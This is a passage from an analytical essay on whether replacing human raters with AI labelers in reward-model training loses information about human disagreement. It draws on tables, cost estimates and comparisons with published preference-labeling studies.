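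The size of the gap matters more when answers differ in several ways at once. Suppose 90% of raters prefer comments that quote the poem correctly to comments that misquote it, a gap of 2.20, and that the scores for tone and accuracy add. Human labels give a tone gap of 1.66, so a blunt, accurate answer beats an encouraging one with a misquotation. With the AI labeler's tone gap of 2.94 and the same accuracy gap, the encouraging answer wins. This reversal depends on the labeler exaggerating tone more than accuracy. If it stretched both gaps by the same factor, the ranking wouldn't change.

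### What each pipeline had to lose

In the next table, "one label" refers to the summary project, InstructGPT and probably most of Anthropic's 2022 data. "Merged" refers to LaMDA, and "kept" refers to the translation and consensus experiments.

| Kind of disagreement | Human pipeline | What training used | What one AI labeler supplies | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote split | One label | Nothing | Its own confidence | Nothing |
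| Vote split | Merged | Nothing after the merge | Its own confidence | Nothing in training, but possibly a file of votes |
| Vote split | Kept | Each comparison's vote shares | Its own confidence | Most of it |
| Preference rate | One label | The raters' rate, such as 84/16 | Its own rate, such as 95/5 | The raters' rate |
| Preference rate | Merged | An exaggerated rate, such as 93/7 or 97/3 | Its own rate | Little of the spread, but the raters no longer decide which side wins |
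| Preference rate | Kept | The raters' rate, measured more precisely | Its own rate | The raters' rate |
| Who disagreed | One label | Nothing | One model with one prompt | Nothing in training, but possibly rater IDs |
| Who disagreed | Merged | Nothing | One model with one prompt | Nothing in training, but possibly rater IDs |
| Who disagreed | Kept | Each person's preferences, in the consensus system | One model with one prompt | All of it |

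Critics of AI feedback usually object that it discards the vote split or the dissenters' identity. Those losses are serious in pipelines that kept several labels per item, but none of the teams that built a general chat assistant trained on such data. Those teams could instead have lost the preference rate, which is easy to miss because no single record in the dataset contains it.

The table assumes one labeler. A panel of models could supply a kind of vote split, but how much the models disagree depends on the task. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had three more models re-annotate 2,400 answers to legal questions, then rebuilt its preference pairs from the new annotations. Only 1.2% of the pairs reversed direction, whereas a second rater drawn from an 84/16 population would reverse the first one's label 27% of the time. This agreement isn't surprising,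 since the criteria were things like faithfulness and correctness. The eight judges in *LLMAdBench* agreed only 73% of the time when choosing between A, B and a tie on answers containing labeled advertisements, and 69% when the advertisements had no label. On questions like that, different models can vary about as much as people do.

Split votes among AI labelers can also indicate where people are unsure. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) describes a test on 100 pairs of grammar corrections, each with three AI votes and judgments from four people. People agreed with one another more on the 50 pairs where the AI votes were unanimous than on the 50 that split two to one. When the people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it 77.4% of the time on the unanimous pairs and 57.9% on the split ones. The researchers used this vote information, which single-label pipelines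 lacked, to remove the split pairs before training.

### Training on human labels and on AI labels

A few studies have trained reward models on both kinds of label, so their results can be compared with those expected from the arithmetic.

Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 relabel three public datasets: OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For each dataset, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on the AI labels, then tuned a chat model against each. The second column below shows how often the reward models trained on human labels agreed with human labels they hadn't seen, and the third shows the same for those trained on AI labels.

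| Task | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels | What evaluators thought of the tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | Beat the untuned model 73% (human) and 71% (AI) of the time |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | Beat the untuned model 64% (human) and 63% (AI) of the time |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | Harmless 76% (human) and 88% (AI) of the time |

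In direct comparisons, evaluators chose the AI-trained model 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, and neither figure was distinguishable from a tie. AI labels lowered the reward models' accuracy by two to eight points, but evaluators detected no loss of quality in the chat models.

The drop in accuracy still helps show what changed. A reward model that picks the less popular side of an 80/20 comparison matches a random rater 20% of the time instead of 80%. If all the extra misses on summaries came from 80/20 comparisons, the AI-trained model picked the less popular side in about 9% more of the comparisons than the human-trained one. If they came from 60/40 comparisons, the figure would be about 25%. In these cases the labels favor the less popular summary, which no measure of the labeler's spread would reveal.

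The study did not measure how the spread of the labels affected training. The AI labels were soft, but the accuracy test counts only which answer a model prefers. Three evaluators ranked each set of answers, so the study did have small vote splits for the finished models. It reports that the evaluators agreed reasonably well, but it publishes average win rates rather than the splits. A 50% win rate could mean that nobody could tell two models apart, or that half of the evaluators firmly preferred one and half the other.

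They also tried pooling human and AI labels for the summary task, which might have restored some human variation. The resulting model beat the untuned one 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The pooled data also included new comparisons that only the AI had labeled, so this wasn't a clean test of mixing the two sources.

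Dubois and colleagues did measure spread, and their crowdworkers' labels varied more than GPT-4's and produced the better chat model. But the researchers had kept only the 16 of 34 crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time, a screening test much like InstructGPT's. Since these crowdworkers also judged the final models, the advantage of their labels may mostly reflect a shared taste.

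*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) found that human choices agreed with machine-generated quality scores on 68% of about 5,200 comparisons. When models were trained on each set of labels, the machine's labels gave better performance on the comparisons where the two disagreed.

That result is less damaging to the human labels than it looks, because the experiment can't show whether they were wrong or only unpopular. Suppose a machine always picked the more popular answer and one random person labeled each comparison. Whenever the two disagreed, the person would hold the minority view. If you train on only those comparisons, the human dataset consists entirely of minority votes, so it will do worse on any test that rewards the popular answer. In the full dataset, the same votes would only have narrowed the popular answer's lead.

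Two other comparisons are harder to use here. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) surveys several kinds of machine-made data, including preferences, and reports that language models often miss minority perspectives and complex preferences and that models trained on their output can perform worse. That fits the concern about preference rates, but the survey covers a wide range of tasks and uses models from 2023. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares human and AI labels for helpfulness and summarization, using a Qwen model as the AI labeler. Its AI-labeled answers come from a different generator than the human-labeled ones, so any difference in results would mix the effect of the labels with the effect of the text.

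None of these studies trained models on human and AI labels for the same comparisons and then checked the models against several people's votes per item. As a result, there is very little evidence about how AI labels affect the views of raters in the minority, though there is good evidence that they preserve average quality.

### Whether anyone could have recovered it later

Even if developers ignored disagreement in training, human labels might have preserved it for later study with better methods. The best example is Zhang and colleagues' release of the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Distributional preference learning needs only anonymous single labels, and Shirali and colleagues' correction needs only a record of which labels came from the same person. An AI-labeled dataset contains no human disagreement for these methods to find.

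I think this is the strongest case that something was lost that the table doesn't count.

 

Developers can release only the rater information their pipelines recorded, and that varied. InstructGPT's researchers had one vote on most comparisons, so they had no file of vote splits to publish. They knew which rater had supplied each label, but outsiders couldn't use that information because OpenAI didn't release the comparisons with the paper. Lee and colleagues describe each example in Anthropic's public comparisons as a conversation with a preferred answer and a rejected one. OpenAI's summarization data are the most useful of the older sets because they include confidence ratings and, for some comparisons, the extra votes that Gooding and Mansoor used.

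Published datasets could also hide disagreement. HelpSteer2's first release left out the most disputed items, so anyone who worked from it would have concluded that the raters agreed more than they did.

A developer can also measure disagreement by buying more human labels, before or after switching to AI labels. Dubois and colleagues paid about $3,000 for one human label on each of 10,000 comparisons, or 30 cents apiece. At that price, two new labels on each of 500 comparisons would cost $300. If the raters agreed 73% of the time, the margin of error would be about four points. Assuming raters split in the same proportion on every comparison, that would put the split between roughly 81/19 and 87/13.

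Developers can still measure human agreement after an AI has labeled the data, because the prompts and answers remain. This takes one more label per comparison if a human label is already on file and two if there is only an AI label, so the switch adds about 30 cents for each comparison that someone later wants to check. (The old label only saves money if the new raters come from the same population as the old one.) Four human votes on all 10,000 comparisons would cost about $9,000 on top of existing human labels, or $12,000 starting from AI labels. Those sums are small for a large AI company, so it is hard to argue that the switch made the information unaffordable, and developers could have bought it at any time but mostly didn't.

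Recovered votes don't automatically help, either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which had people and AI labelers build preference data together, reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn spurious patterns, such as scoring certain text formats higher. The project got better results by specifying in advance what each preference was about and avoiding conflicts. A developer who paid for the dissenting votes and then pooled them without recording who cast them could run into the same problem.

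### Whether the human pipelines had already lost everything

A pool of people can change what a reward model learns without anyone recording their disagreement. Replacing them with an AI labeler may therefore discard something even if vote splits and rater IDs went unused and tuning flattens the preference rate anyway.

The rate depends on who is in the pool. If a developer hires more raters who like blunt comments and their share rises from 20% to 40%, the gap in favor of encouragement falls from 1.39 to 0.41 with one label per comparison, and from 2.79 to 0.77 with majorities of five. If the share passes 50%, blunt comments are favored under both methods. Merging labels exaggerates the pool's preference, but that preference still depends on the raters. A single AI labeler with a fixed prompt gives the same labels regardless of how users' tastes differ or change.

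Even a labeler that always sides with the majority can change the outcome. In the earlier example with three kinds of comments, single labels put the mixed answer first, because of the Borda result, although 60% of raters preferred pure encouragement. An AI labeler that took the majority's side on every pair would choose encouragement over both alternatives, and the reward model would rank encouragement first. By the usual test this labeler is perfect, since it never disagrees with the majority, and it has removed the minority's influence on the ranking completely. (Majority votes from a very large panel would have done the same thing, so against that baseline the AI labeler changes nothing.)

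The AI labeler may not even side with the majority of human raters. A small study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), had three people and three AI judges score explanations of human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the people, but each judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average. The people's alpha was low partly because their scores were usually within a point of each other, and alpha is low when scores barely vary. Noise in the human average also limits how well any judge can match it. Still, the judges agreed more with one another than with the people.

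Zhang and colleagues report the clearest case of an AI labeler taking one side where people disagree. On the 21 divisive WildBench prompts where some chatbots complied and others refused, the benchmark's AI judge preferred the complying answer every time. On six unclear prompts where a chatbot asked the user what they meant, the judge preferred another answer five times. MultiPref's votes show that people are often divided over refusals and clarifying questions, and a reward model's training data would contain almost none of that disagreement if it came from this judge's choices.

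A developer can adjust an AI labeler's preferences, for instance by rewriting its principles or by training it on human choices. Training on human choices can teach the labeler to prefer one response to another about as often as the raters did. Those human rates never represented the public, since developers picked the raters. But they partly reflected the judgment of people the developer hadn't instructed on every point, and with a single AI labeler that part depends on the developer's choice of model and prompt.
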